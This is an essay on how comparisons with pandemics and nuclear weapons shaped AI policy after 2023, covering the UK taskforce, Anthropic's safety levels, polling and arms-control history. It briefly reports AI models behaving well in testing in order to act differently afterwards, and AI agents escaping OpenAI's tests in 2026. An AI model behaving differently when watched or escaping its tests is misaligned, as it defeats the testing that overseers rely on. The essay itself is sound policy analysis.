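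By 18 June the emphasis had changed, and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put safety research first, in preparation for the summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers repeated the comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce and promised the same "agility and delegated authority", meaning the chair and his staff could make decisions themselves. Like Bingham, Hogarth was an investor from outside government who worked unpaid and reported to the prime minister. He had also criticised how fast companies were developing advanced AI.

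The taskforce's purpose shifted from adoption towards safety between the two announcements, while the comparison with vaccines stayed the same, so the comparison can't have done much to determine that purpose. The 2023 statement appeared between the announcements and may have contributed to the shift.

### Hogarth's first eleven weeks

Hogarth gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September, and the transcript is in its *Large language models* (2023). By then ministers had renamed his group the Frontier AI Taskforce, after the most advanced or "frontier" models. He said its core objective was "state capacity", meaning enough experts inside government to test AI without relying on the companies. When he arrived, the science department had one researcher with a machine learning background, who had dropped out of a PhD. Eleven weeks later the taskforce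 had ten specialists, although private firms were offering such people ten times the salary. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

Hogarth's recruitment suggests that the government had copied the speed of the vaccine programme. Its goal was harder to copy. Doses of a working vaccine were an obvious measure of the Vaccine Taskforce's success. When the committee's chair asked what the public would get for its money, Hogarth said he would feel he had done a good job if the average person felt safer and saw a tangible benefit in daily life. But how safe people feel can differ from how safe a technology is.

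The two taskforces also had different relationships with companies. The vaccine taskforce was buying what companies wanted to sell, whereas Hogarth's staff had to look for faults in the products of companies whose cooperation they needed. During the pandemic, a separate regulator decided whether each vaccine was safe enough to use. Britain copied the taskforce for AI but had no equivalent regulator, so the companies' promise of early access to their models was voluntary.

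Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, objected that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She told Hogarth that she had been in his position. Harding had run NHS Test and Trace, England's contact-tracing programme, which also had an outsider in charge and had to move fast. Its budget was £37 billion over two years, and in 2021 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that there was still no clear evidence of how effective it had been. Ministers naturally chose to copy the pandemic programme that people remembered as a success, but Test and Trace suggests that speed and an outside leader do not guarantee a good result.

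Witnesses at the hearing also compared AI with in vitro fertilisation, which was regulated more slowly. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI research, recalled that Britain had taken 12 years to pass a law on the technique after its first successful use in 1978. The law followed a preparatory inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Innes thought that Britain could not take that long over AI. Harding drew a different lesson, pointing out that Warnock "was a philosopher, not a biologist". Hogarth replied that the order of work mattered, and that he had put national security first because delay there could cause large-scale harm. That order is reasonable for an emergency programme, but it depends on the assumption that AI is an emergency.

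### From taskforce to institute

In November 2023 Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The next government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would focus on serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias, which Sunak had included. The institute is now a directorate of the science department. It studies what advanced AI can do and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks, but it does not license models and cannot forbid a company from releasing one.

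The institute still has the prime minister's attention. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. A month earlier, Taylor (2026) had reported in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that it kept Britain in touch with the United States and China as they built more powerful systems, but was "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. That difficulty goes back to the vaccine taskforce on which the institute was modelled. A vaccine taskforce can finish its work without forcing a company to do anything, but an institute that finds a dangerous AI system may need somebody with the power to stop its release.

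### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

Companies borrowed from biology as well. American health agencies sort laboratory work with germs into four biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous germs. Work at level 1 needs little more than a bench and a sink, while scientists at level 4 may wear full-body suits with their own air supply. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy with AI Safety Levels "modeled loosely" on this system. More capable models would need stronger safeguards, and the company would have to pause training if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

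The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 keeps the name of the levels but now uses them only to describe the safeguards on existing models. For future models, the company prefers to ask for a strong argument that they are safe, because it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid".

| Level | Laboratory biosafety | AI Safety Level in 2023 | Requirements in July 2026 |
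|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Germs not known to make healthy adults ill | No meaningful catastrophic risk, as with a chess program | No fixed list |
| 2 | Moderate hazards, such as salmonella | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but no more useful than a search engine | No fixed list |
| 3 | Germs that can kill people who inhale them, such as tuberculosis | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act autonomously | Filters on dangerous requests and answers, access controls, constant attempts to break the safeguards, and security measures |
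| 4 | Often fatal diseases that are hard to treat, such as Ebola | Not yet defined | Dropped as a future standard |

Only Level 3 has detailed content today. Anthropic first applied it in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it was meant to make models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to stop people stealing the weights. The company had not established that the new model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but could not rule it out. A microbiologist usually knows which germ is in the dish before choosing a laboratory, but an AI developer has to train a model before finding out what it can do.

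A laboratory also keeps its germs inside, whereas Anthropic sells the public access to its models and tries to contain only certain answers. This kind of containment can fail without anyone noticing. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that for eleven months the company's filters had not covered its contractors' conversations.

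The biggest difference is who writes the rules. Government agencies set biosafety levels, and a laboratory can't lower them to keep up with a faster competitor. Anthropic wrote its own levels, and in February 2026 it gave up its commitment to pause. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, accept that this problem is real, and add that the old levels gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached the next one, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The loss of the commitment worried them at first, but they came to think that honesty about it was better than a promise nobody would keep. Their argument is fair to Anthropic, and it is also a good reason to have somebody else set the levels.

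On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). In the essay behind the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still called a halt to AI *development* infeasible and undesirable.

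The idea of matching safeguards to a model's abilities has spread beyond Anthropic. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks and report that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Biosafety has probably influenced AI companies' practices more than the IAEA has, although few people would recognise the connection.

### AI as a possible cause of a pandemic

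Taskforces and safety levels are institutional models, and either could be useful even if AI had nothing to do with disease. But officials increasingly claimed that AI might also help somebody start a pandemic. Britain's white paper of March 2023 barely mentioned biosecurity. In September, Hogarth told the Lords that an AI very capable of manipulating biology could "lower the barriers to entry" for a biological attack, and gave this as a reason to bring AI researchers together with the government's own experts on such attacks. Kamala Harris made a similar point in London seven weeks later.

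By October 2026, three and a half years after ministers borrowed a method from the vaccine programme, the government had announced funding for work on the pathway. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments for a laboratory that would use AI to strengthen Britain's defences against biological threats. The lab is meant to help detect threats and develop vaccines, according to *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* (Moon, 2026). EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026) reported that a National AI Biosecurity Initiative was the largest single programme in the government's new AI spending plan.

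The evidence that AI increases the danger of a biological attack has grown, though much of it comes from AI companies. In January 2024 RAND reported an exercise in which teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. Models have improved a great deal since then. By 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its best model would give real help to people with basic scientific training, and Brent and McKelvey argued that the leading models already did. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*).

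That announcement is evidence that people with relevant training try to use AI for suspicious work, and that a developer can catch some of them. It is weaker evidence that AI's help would have been decisive, because trained scientists already know a good deal, and "could support" also covers research with peaceful uses. It also provides no information about the people a company fails to catch. Amodei argues that the risk depends on the safeguards developers choose, which is true of models that stay on a company's servers but much less true of open models.

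Even a successful attack would probably cause a catastrophe, not extinction. Anthropic's policy covers new weapons whose consequences would be "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19", a disease that killed roughly one person in 500 by the end of 2021. COVID-19 has thus become a benchmark for catastrophic harm from AI.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's policy, as rewritten in February 2026, still covers chemical and biological weapons but no longer covers nuclear and radiological ones. The company gave no reason, but they suggest it may now think AI is unlikely to lead to catastrophe through nuclear or radiological weapons. Of the two dangers named in the 2023 statement, the pandemic is the one a developer now treats as something its own product might cause.

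### How far AI resembles a virus

Scientists can study past pandemics. They know roughly how often influenza has caused one, how respiratory viruses spread and how immunity works, so they can estimate the chance of another and test a vaccine against it. They have no comparable knowledge about extinction from AI, so the comparison with pandemics makes that risk seem better supported by evidence than it is.

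A virus also has no strategy. A new variant may evade a vaccine, but only through evolution, whereas AI models may behave well during testing in order to act differently afterwards, as the UN panel has warned. If this problem gets worse, testing will be much less reliable for AI than it was for vaccines, and testing is the main job of the institute that grew out of the taskforce. The difference is smaller for an engineered pandemic than for a natural one, because a person who uses AI to design a pathogen does act strategically.

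The best part of the comparison is about growth. People who lived through early 2020 learned how fast a small number can become a large one. If cases double every four days, 100 infections become more than 100,000 in 40 days, and a government that waits until hospitals are full acts too late. Hogarth made the same point about AI to the Lords, though he did not mention COVID-19 when he discussed growth. He said that the computing resources behind a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade, and that exponential growth always takes people by surprise. That is between 26 and 27 doublings, or one about every four and a half months.

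Hogarth's point is a good reason to act before the harm is obvious. However, doctors can measure the rate at which infections lead to deaths, while nobody knows how much harm follows from a doubling of compute. An epidemic also slows when it runs out of people to infect, whereas growth in compute depends on investors, who might stop paying. Hogarth expected that growth to continue, perhaps less quickly, because there was so much money to make.

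### Why critics objected less

Critics focused far more on the nuclear comparison than on the pandemic one, probably because it came with a more demanding proposal. An IAEA for AI would need the consent of rival powers, while the Vaccine Taskforce was only a template for a British office with £100 million to spend. The peers who questioned Hogarth asked about his staff, advisers and investments, as they might have with the head of any new public body.

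The nuclear comparison was more prominent than the pandemic one. Guterres left out pandemics in June 2023, and nuclear war makes a better headline than a pandemic. People who accepted that AI might help make a pathogen also had less reason to object to the pandemic comparison.

People accepted the comparison with pandemics too easily. Nuclear experts forced supporters of an AI inspectorate to explain what inspectors would count and who would punish violations, but few people asked whether a body designed to buy vaccines was a good model for one that had to judge the safety of AI. The AI body's lack of legal power was still a problem three years later.

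### Did warnings about pandemics lead to preparation?

Hendrycks said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, but governments had already listed them as a risk. Britain had ranked pandemic influenza among its gravest national risks for more than a decade. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an international comparison of readiness for epidemics, ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both then had more deaths than many countries that had scored lower. The official British inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans were for influenza and assumed that the disease would spread whatever the government did.

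Governments had therefore heard the warnings and acted on some of them, but their plans were too narrow. A country that prepares only for AI-assisted biological weapons could make the same mistake if the main danger turns out to be a loss of control over AI. Work on one danger can still help with another if it produces tools that people can adapt. Researchers at Oxford had been working on a vaccine for MERS, a disease related to COVID-19, and adapted that technology when COVID-19 appeared.

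South Korea prepared better than most countries after an outbreak of MERS killed 38 people there in 2015. It changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, and in early 2020 it was testing large numbers of people while richer countries were still short of kits. Years of warnings had not led other countries to prepare as well. The larger disaster of Covid-19 has led to change more slowly. The World Health Organization's members took more than three years to agree a pandemic treaty, which they adopted in May 2025, and they left the hardest question, how to share samples of pathogens and the vaccines made from them, for later negotiation.

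Governments seem to have responded more to experience than to warnings. To prevent extinction from AI, they would have to learn from smaller failures, as South Korea did from its MERS outbreak. One such failure was the escape of AI agents from OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026.

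## Did the comparisons persuade people, or distract them?

Most Americans agreed with the 2023 statement within days of its release. When pollsters ask people which danger is most likely to end humanity, AI ranks well below nuclear war and usually below pandemics. These findings are compatible, because a person can want governments to work on AI and still think nuclear war is more likely to end humanity.

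### Polls on the statement

On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to American adults it had recruited online. It kept the answers of the 2,407 people who passed attention checks and adjusted them to match the population. It estimated that 59 per cent of adults agreed with the statement, 26 per cent disagreed and 12 per cent were neutral.

Everyone in the poll read the whole sentence, so nobody can tell how much the mention of pandemics and nuclear war contributed. Many people were already receptive. In April, Rethink Priorities estimated that 70 per cent of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In mid-May, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), most Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation.

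Agreeing with the statement also took little commitment. In the June poll, 68 per cent said they worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. Half put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 15 per cent or more, but the most common answer was about 1 per cent.

*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 23 per cent of those who disagreed with the statement rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, while a larger share said that other problems mattered more. More people therefore objected to how the statement ranked AI risk than to the prediction of extinction, although some might have raised other problems even if the statement had named none.

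Other pollsters have reused the exact wording. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023, but about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. In March 2026 they surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote, and 93 per cent agreed before the talk began. People who choose to attend a talk on extinction are hardly typical, and the three groups differ too much to reveal a trend. AI Impacts, a research group, also warns that the AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the July poll, campaigns for caution, and that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda too.

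### How the public ranks the dangers

The June poll did not ask people to compare AI with other dangers, but several other polls did.

| Poll | What people chose or named | Nuclear war | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | The single most likely cause of extinction | 42% | 8% | 4% |
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Every danger that concerned them at least somewhat | 66% | 53% | 46% |
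| YouGov, Britain, June 2023 | Up to three likely causes, from a list | 55% | 29% | 17% |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, summer 2024 | Three likely causes, in their own words | 42% | 37% | 9% |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Up to three likely causes, from a list | 55% | 26% | 16% |

YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported that the British figure for AI had been only 7 per cent in February 2022. No other danger on the list rose in the meantime. But YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found almost the same figure in the United States two years later, and AI still ranked below asteroids there.

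Poll results depend heavily on the form of the question. For the 2024 poll in the table, Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 people to write down three possible causes of extinction without showing them a list. They suggest two reasons why so few wrote down AI. People may not think of it until somebody mentions it, or they may think of it and fear looking silly. If the second explanation is right, the embarrassment that the 2023 statement was supposed to end among experts was still common among the British public a year later.

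These polls measure which danger people think is most likely, whereas the statement was about priority. A YouGov poll in Britain in June 2023 came closer to measuring priority. It found that 64 per cent wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from AI, up 20 points from a year earlier. The figures for nuclear threats and pandemics were 88 and 87 per cent. On this evidence, the public was willing to add AI to a list with nuclear threats and pandemics, though not yet at the same level.

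Concern had grown by autumn 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But more of them worried about people using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 per cent). *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) described an annual survey of fears in which AI's effect on politics ranked third, behind corrupt officials and American involvement in another world war. That suggests AI has become an ordinary political worry, which is different from a fear of extinction.

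A worry can be widespread without affecting how people vote. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A politician reading those numbers would see permission to act on AI but little pressure to do so.

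Elites may rank the dangers differently from the public. Experts and leaders surveyed by the World Economic Forum for 2025–2026 ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" fifth among the most severe risks of the next ten years, while nuclear and biological weapons did not make the top ten. The AI category covers harms from job losses upwards, so the ranking doesn't show which dangers respondents thought most likely to cause extinction.

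### Has anyone tested the comparison itself?

A simple experiment could measure how the comparison affects agreement. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would read that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The other half would read the same statement with the mention of pandemics and nuclear war added. No published experiment appears to have done this, though several have tested related questions.

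In April 2023, YouGov tested whether citing signatories affected support for a six-month pause on some AI development. It randomly divided 1,000 Americans into three groups and asked each about the pause. Support was 57 per cent in the group that saw only the question, and 61 per cent in the group that first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". With about 330 people in each group, the four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

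In the same YouGov poll, 43 per cent of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 46 per cent were concerned about AI ending it and 66 per cent about nuclear weapons doing so. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity must fear that something will. Naming a particular cause seems to make people more worried, so a statement that names nuclear war may alarm readers more than one that does not, though YouGov did not test such a statement.

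Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested AI messages with different themes on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk performed worst, while those about jobs and children performed best. They think this is because people avoid thinking about their own death and don't connect extinction with their own lives. The finding is a warning to campaigners, but it doesn't show whether mentioning nuclear war makes a message about extinction more or less persuasive.

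*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries that varied the design of AI regulation. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want regulation, whatever their political ideology. A comparison with nuclear war might therefore raise support for regulation if it made AI seem riskier, but the experiment did not test such comparisons.

Kestin and Soares measured how people's estimates of the risk changed after they heard arguments about it, in a 13-minute talk and a longer conversation that included objections. The average estimate among the 89 people who answered both surveys rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Those who had known little about the subject moved most, by 12 points, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. Agreement with the statement rose from 93 to 96 per cent. The study had no comparison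 group that heard a different talk, and some listeners may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted.

Bruce Schneier is the clearest case of someone the comparison persuaded, since he said he signed the statement because of it even though he doubted the risk of extinction. One case shows that the comparison can persuade people, but not how often it does.

### The charge of distraction

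Critics feared that the comparison would be so persuasive that it would distract people from other problems with AI. Afina and Lewis complained in June 2023 that hypothetical concerns were "derailing public attention" from legal and ethical problems that AI was already causing. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, had made the same complaint in PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* on the day the statement was released. Baker cited biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and AI's energy use as present harms. Dan Hendrycks replied that ignoring present harms and addressing only present harms would be equally reckless.

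The following week, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in *Existential Risk?* that if regulators spent time stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power had publicly considered allowing, they would have less time for privacy, transparency and competition law. He said those rules would be less convenient for technology companies. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, also urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

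Afina and Lewis were talking about the public's attention, while Ng and the Lords were talking about officials. One claim could be right and the other wrong, and only the claim about the public has been properly tested.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The participants were American, apart from 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the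 style of the *New York Times*.

In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so they asked about those two separately in the second experiment and asked all three questions in the last.

In the first experiment, people who read doomsday headlines rated immediate harms slightly higher than the control group did, by 0.18 on a five-point scale. If the headlines had distracted them from those harms, their ratings should have been lower. The headlines did have an effect, since these readers also rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28. Every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

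In the second experiment, however, people who had read doomsday headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests some distraction. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, the difference just missed statistical significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third and largest experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no *consistent* evidence of distraction, which is fair, though their title is worded more strongly.

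A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further, citing the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The experiments don't settle whether the comparisons distracted officials. Survey participants can rate every danger highly, but a minister who spends an afternoon on extinction has less time for problems such as biased hiring software. The participants also read only a few headlines once, whereas Afina and Lewis were worried about months of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines, not whether they mentioned nuclear war, so they tested the effect of talk of extinction in general rather than the effect of the comparison.

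Testing whether the comparisons distracted officials from present harms would require figures on budgets, staff and parliamentary time for privacy, discrimination and consumer protection, before and after May 2023. Nobody seems to have assembled these figures, and individual cases are mixed. In June 2023 Britain's AI taskforce shifted its focus from a plan to promote and buy AI to safety work, so the change mostly did not displace work on present harms. Ursula von der Leyen read out the statement in a speech that also promoted the AI Act, a law largely about ordinary uses of AI such as hiring and credit. Fear of extinction may have helped efforts to address present harms there, contrary to what critics expected. The critics' best example is Britain's later decision to take its AI institute off work on bias, but the stated reason was security, not extinction.

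### Did the executives gain from it?

Baker called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, whom PopSci also quoted, compared the executives to people shouting "hold me back!" A man who shouts this in a bar wants to look dangerous and doesn't expect a fight. Likewise, a company that compares its product to the atomic bomb is advertising the product's power, which may encourage investors to buy shares. The comparison with pandemics is less flattering because people don't want to own a virus.

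A writer in The Wire, an Indian news site, asked why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" and suggested that responding to a hypothetical threat requires less sacrifice than responding to a present one. A firm can warn about future superintelligence and keep selling its current products, but if it admits that its system discriminates, it may have to withdraw the system or pay compensation.

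Rules can also help the companies that ask for them, by costing smaller rivals a larger share of their money. If every developer had to pay $5 million for a safety audit, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of that revenue, while a start-up with $10 million in the bank would lose half its money. The charge that OpenAI wanted rules for this reason fits its plan of May 2023 badly, because the plan would have exempted every project below a high threshold. The charge fits better if the rivals that mattered were the few firms rich enough to reach the threshold a year or two later.

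Defenders of the statement answered that most of the signatories were academics, who had no models to sell. That is a good reply to the claim that the statement was a marketing exercise.

Sincere people can still help a business. American preachers and illegal liquor sellers both favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales, and the preachers' sincerity did not reduce the sellers' profits. Similarly, the professors' independence does not remove the executives' own interest in signing the statement, and Sunak gave the developers' warning special weight. Some people who discussed the statement online thought the professors gained too, since they could sign a warning about the distant future without changing their own work. That seems unkind to people like Yoshua Bengio, who went on to spend years on the subject.

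None of this shows whether the warning is true. Tobacco companies had a financial reason to deny that smoking causes cancer, and AI companies may have one to exaggerate the danger of AI, but in both cases the risk has to be judged on direct evidence. Some critics have interests of their own. Ng, for example, founded a company that teaches people to build AI. A company's sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than statements signed by its chief executive. By that standard the record is uneven, since Anthropic first dropped its commitment to pause training and later paused the general release of new advanced models.

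The executives did not win public trust by being candid, if that was their aim. In Quinnipiac's poll of September 2026, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### What else changed in spring 2023

Officials began to talk about extinction soon after the statement appeared, but much else had happened in the previous six months. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and millions of people, including ministers and their staff, could try it. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023 and was plainly better. The open letter calling for a pause came out a week later and eventually collected over 33,700 signatures, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Hinton's resignation was front-page news in early May, and Altman testified to the Senate on 16 May.

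Some of the supposed effects of the statement came before it. Britain announced its taskforce in April, and Senator Hawley mentioned the atom bomb and Altman the IAEA two weeks before the statement. British concern about AI rose at some point between February 2022 and June 2023, a period that includes all of these events.

Rethink Priorities' two polls come closest to a before-and-after measurement. Between April and early June, the share of Americans who worried about AI little or not at all in their daily lives fell from 71 to 68 per cent, a change the researchers thought might not be real. Hinton's resignation, the Senate hearing and the statement all came between the two polls. Daily worry is a crude measure, and the June poll was taken only three days after the statement, but the polls give no sign that a frightened public pushed its leaders to act.

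Official papers offer better evidence that the statement had an effect. The British white paper of 29 March, published after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter, hardly mentioned existential risk. By early June the prime minister was talking about it in interviews. White papers take months to write, so the March text may reflect what officials thought in January. Still, the timing suggests that something in April or May, beyond better chatbots, made the subject respectable. Hinton's resignation and the statement are the obvious candidates.

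The leaders almost certainly took some of their wording from the statement. It is much harder to say whether they would have acted differently if the same people had signed a sentence that ended at "global priority" and left out the comparisons.

Two other episodes allow a rough test. The pause letter had famous signatories but did not mention nuclear war, and governments did not do what it asked. Hawley compared AI to the atomic bomb without any co-signatories, and his remark led to no proposal for an institution. This might suggest that a warning needs both famous signatories and a nuclear comparison. But the pause letter also asked for a great deal, and the heads of the leading laboratories did not sign it. Either could explain why it failed, and Hawley was only one senator asking a question. The signatories look more important than the comparison, mainly because Sunak gave their warning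 as his reason to act and never argued from nuclear history.

Private papers could settle whether the comparison shaped policy, as they did for Khong's study of Vietnam. Successive drafts of Sunak's speech of 26 October would show whether his staff began with the list of signatories and added nuclear war for effect, or began with nuclear war and added the signatories. A memo in which advisers used the history of arms control to work out what Britain should do about AI would be strong evidence that the comparison shaped policy. If the memos discuss only who had signed and the press coverage, the comparison was probably added only for effect. Britain normally transfers government papers to its National Archives after 20 years, so papers from autumn 2023 would be due there in 2043.

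## Does the nuclear comparison argue for restraint or for a race?

Nuclear history has precedents for both a race and restraint. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret through the Manhattan Project, largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. Within a year of bombing Hiroshima, it proposed putting the technology under an international authority. Since 2024, American officials have mostly drawn on the Manhattan Project. People who want to slow AI down have drawn on deterrence and arms control, but they increasingly argue without using a precedent.

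### The Baruch Plan

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN commission on the control of atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it the next month. The American government then needed a proposal, so a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company, turned to consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would own or run every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Countries could still do work that could not easily lead to a bomb. The report argued that inspectors could never keep up with rival national programmes. But if the authority alone could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a warning in itself. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme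 relied on openness rather than immediate punishment, and so depended on Soviet cooperation.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, added a demand for swift punishment of violators that no country could veto. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Joshua Williams (2005) of the Carnegie Endowment calls the plan revolutionary. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system of control was working.

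Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban and destroy all atomic weapons and settle the controls afterwards. Under Baruch's plan the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had the only bombs. Without a veto, it could also have faced punishment by a UN in which most members sided with the United States. A 2026 LessWrong post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, describes the American side of the bargain as "a pinky promise". But Gromyko's proposal would have left the Americans disarmed with no way to check whether anyone else was building a bomb. The Soviet Union already had a secret programme, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949.

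Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied this period for lessons about AI. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two countries had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American government had given up whatever hope it had in international control, so Baruch was presenting a plan his own side hardly expected to succeed.

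Zaidi and Dafoe's more encouraging finding is that a proposal that would normally seem naive can become official policy when people are frightened enough. Officials who cared mainly about national power supported international control, and Zaidi and Dafoe think such support may be essential. They also found that supporters had different reasons and that some were cynical. The signatories of the 2023 statement were similarly mixed, ranging from people who expected extinction to one who did not believe in the risk.

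Zaidi and Dafoe had far better sources on the Americans than on the Soviets. They note that the great powers know more about each other now than they did in 1946, which should make agreement easier. But they also note that a country that can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons gains little from having more, whereas there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being an advantage. A country ahead in AI would therefore have less reason to stop.

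Campaigners and legislators have still tried to learn from the failure of 1946. In 1972 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presented it as instructive for the upcoming second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the superpowers' negotiations to limit missiles. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames the failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and takes the later agreements as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate. An advocate of racing could use the same events to argue that control was never possible, and that the Americans were lucky to have the bomb first.

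### A Manhattan Project for AI

By 2024, American officials were using the comparison in several ways. In March, a report that the State Department commissioned from the consultancy Gladstone AI compared the possible effect of advanced AI on global security to the introduction of nuclear weapons. In April, four senators led by Mitt Romney proposed federal oversight of powerful models to stop people using them for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attacks. On 16 November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

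Three days after the Lima meeting, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report. The commissioners' leading recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, which they described as AI that would match or surpass the best human minds at every task. Congress would authorise the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give its highest priority rating to the industry's supplies.

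The commissioners used the Manhattan Project as an institutional model for building a dangerous technology, whereas Altman had used the IAEA as a model for inspecting it. The commissioners did not explain in their recommendation how anyone would control a system that could outthink its makers.

The Manhattan Project also offers a warning about races. As Zaidi and Dafoe note, the German bomb programme did not progress far. Allied intelligence had largely established this by late 1944, but the project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave it on grounds of conscience. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons then lasted only four years. A government that wants to copy the project therefore needs good evidence that its rival is racing and some idea of what it would do with a short lead.

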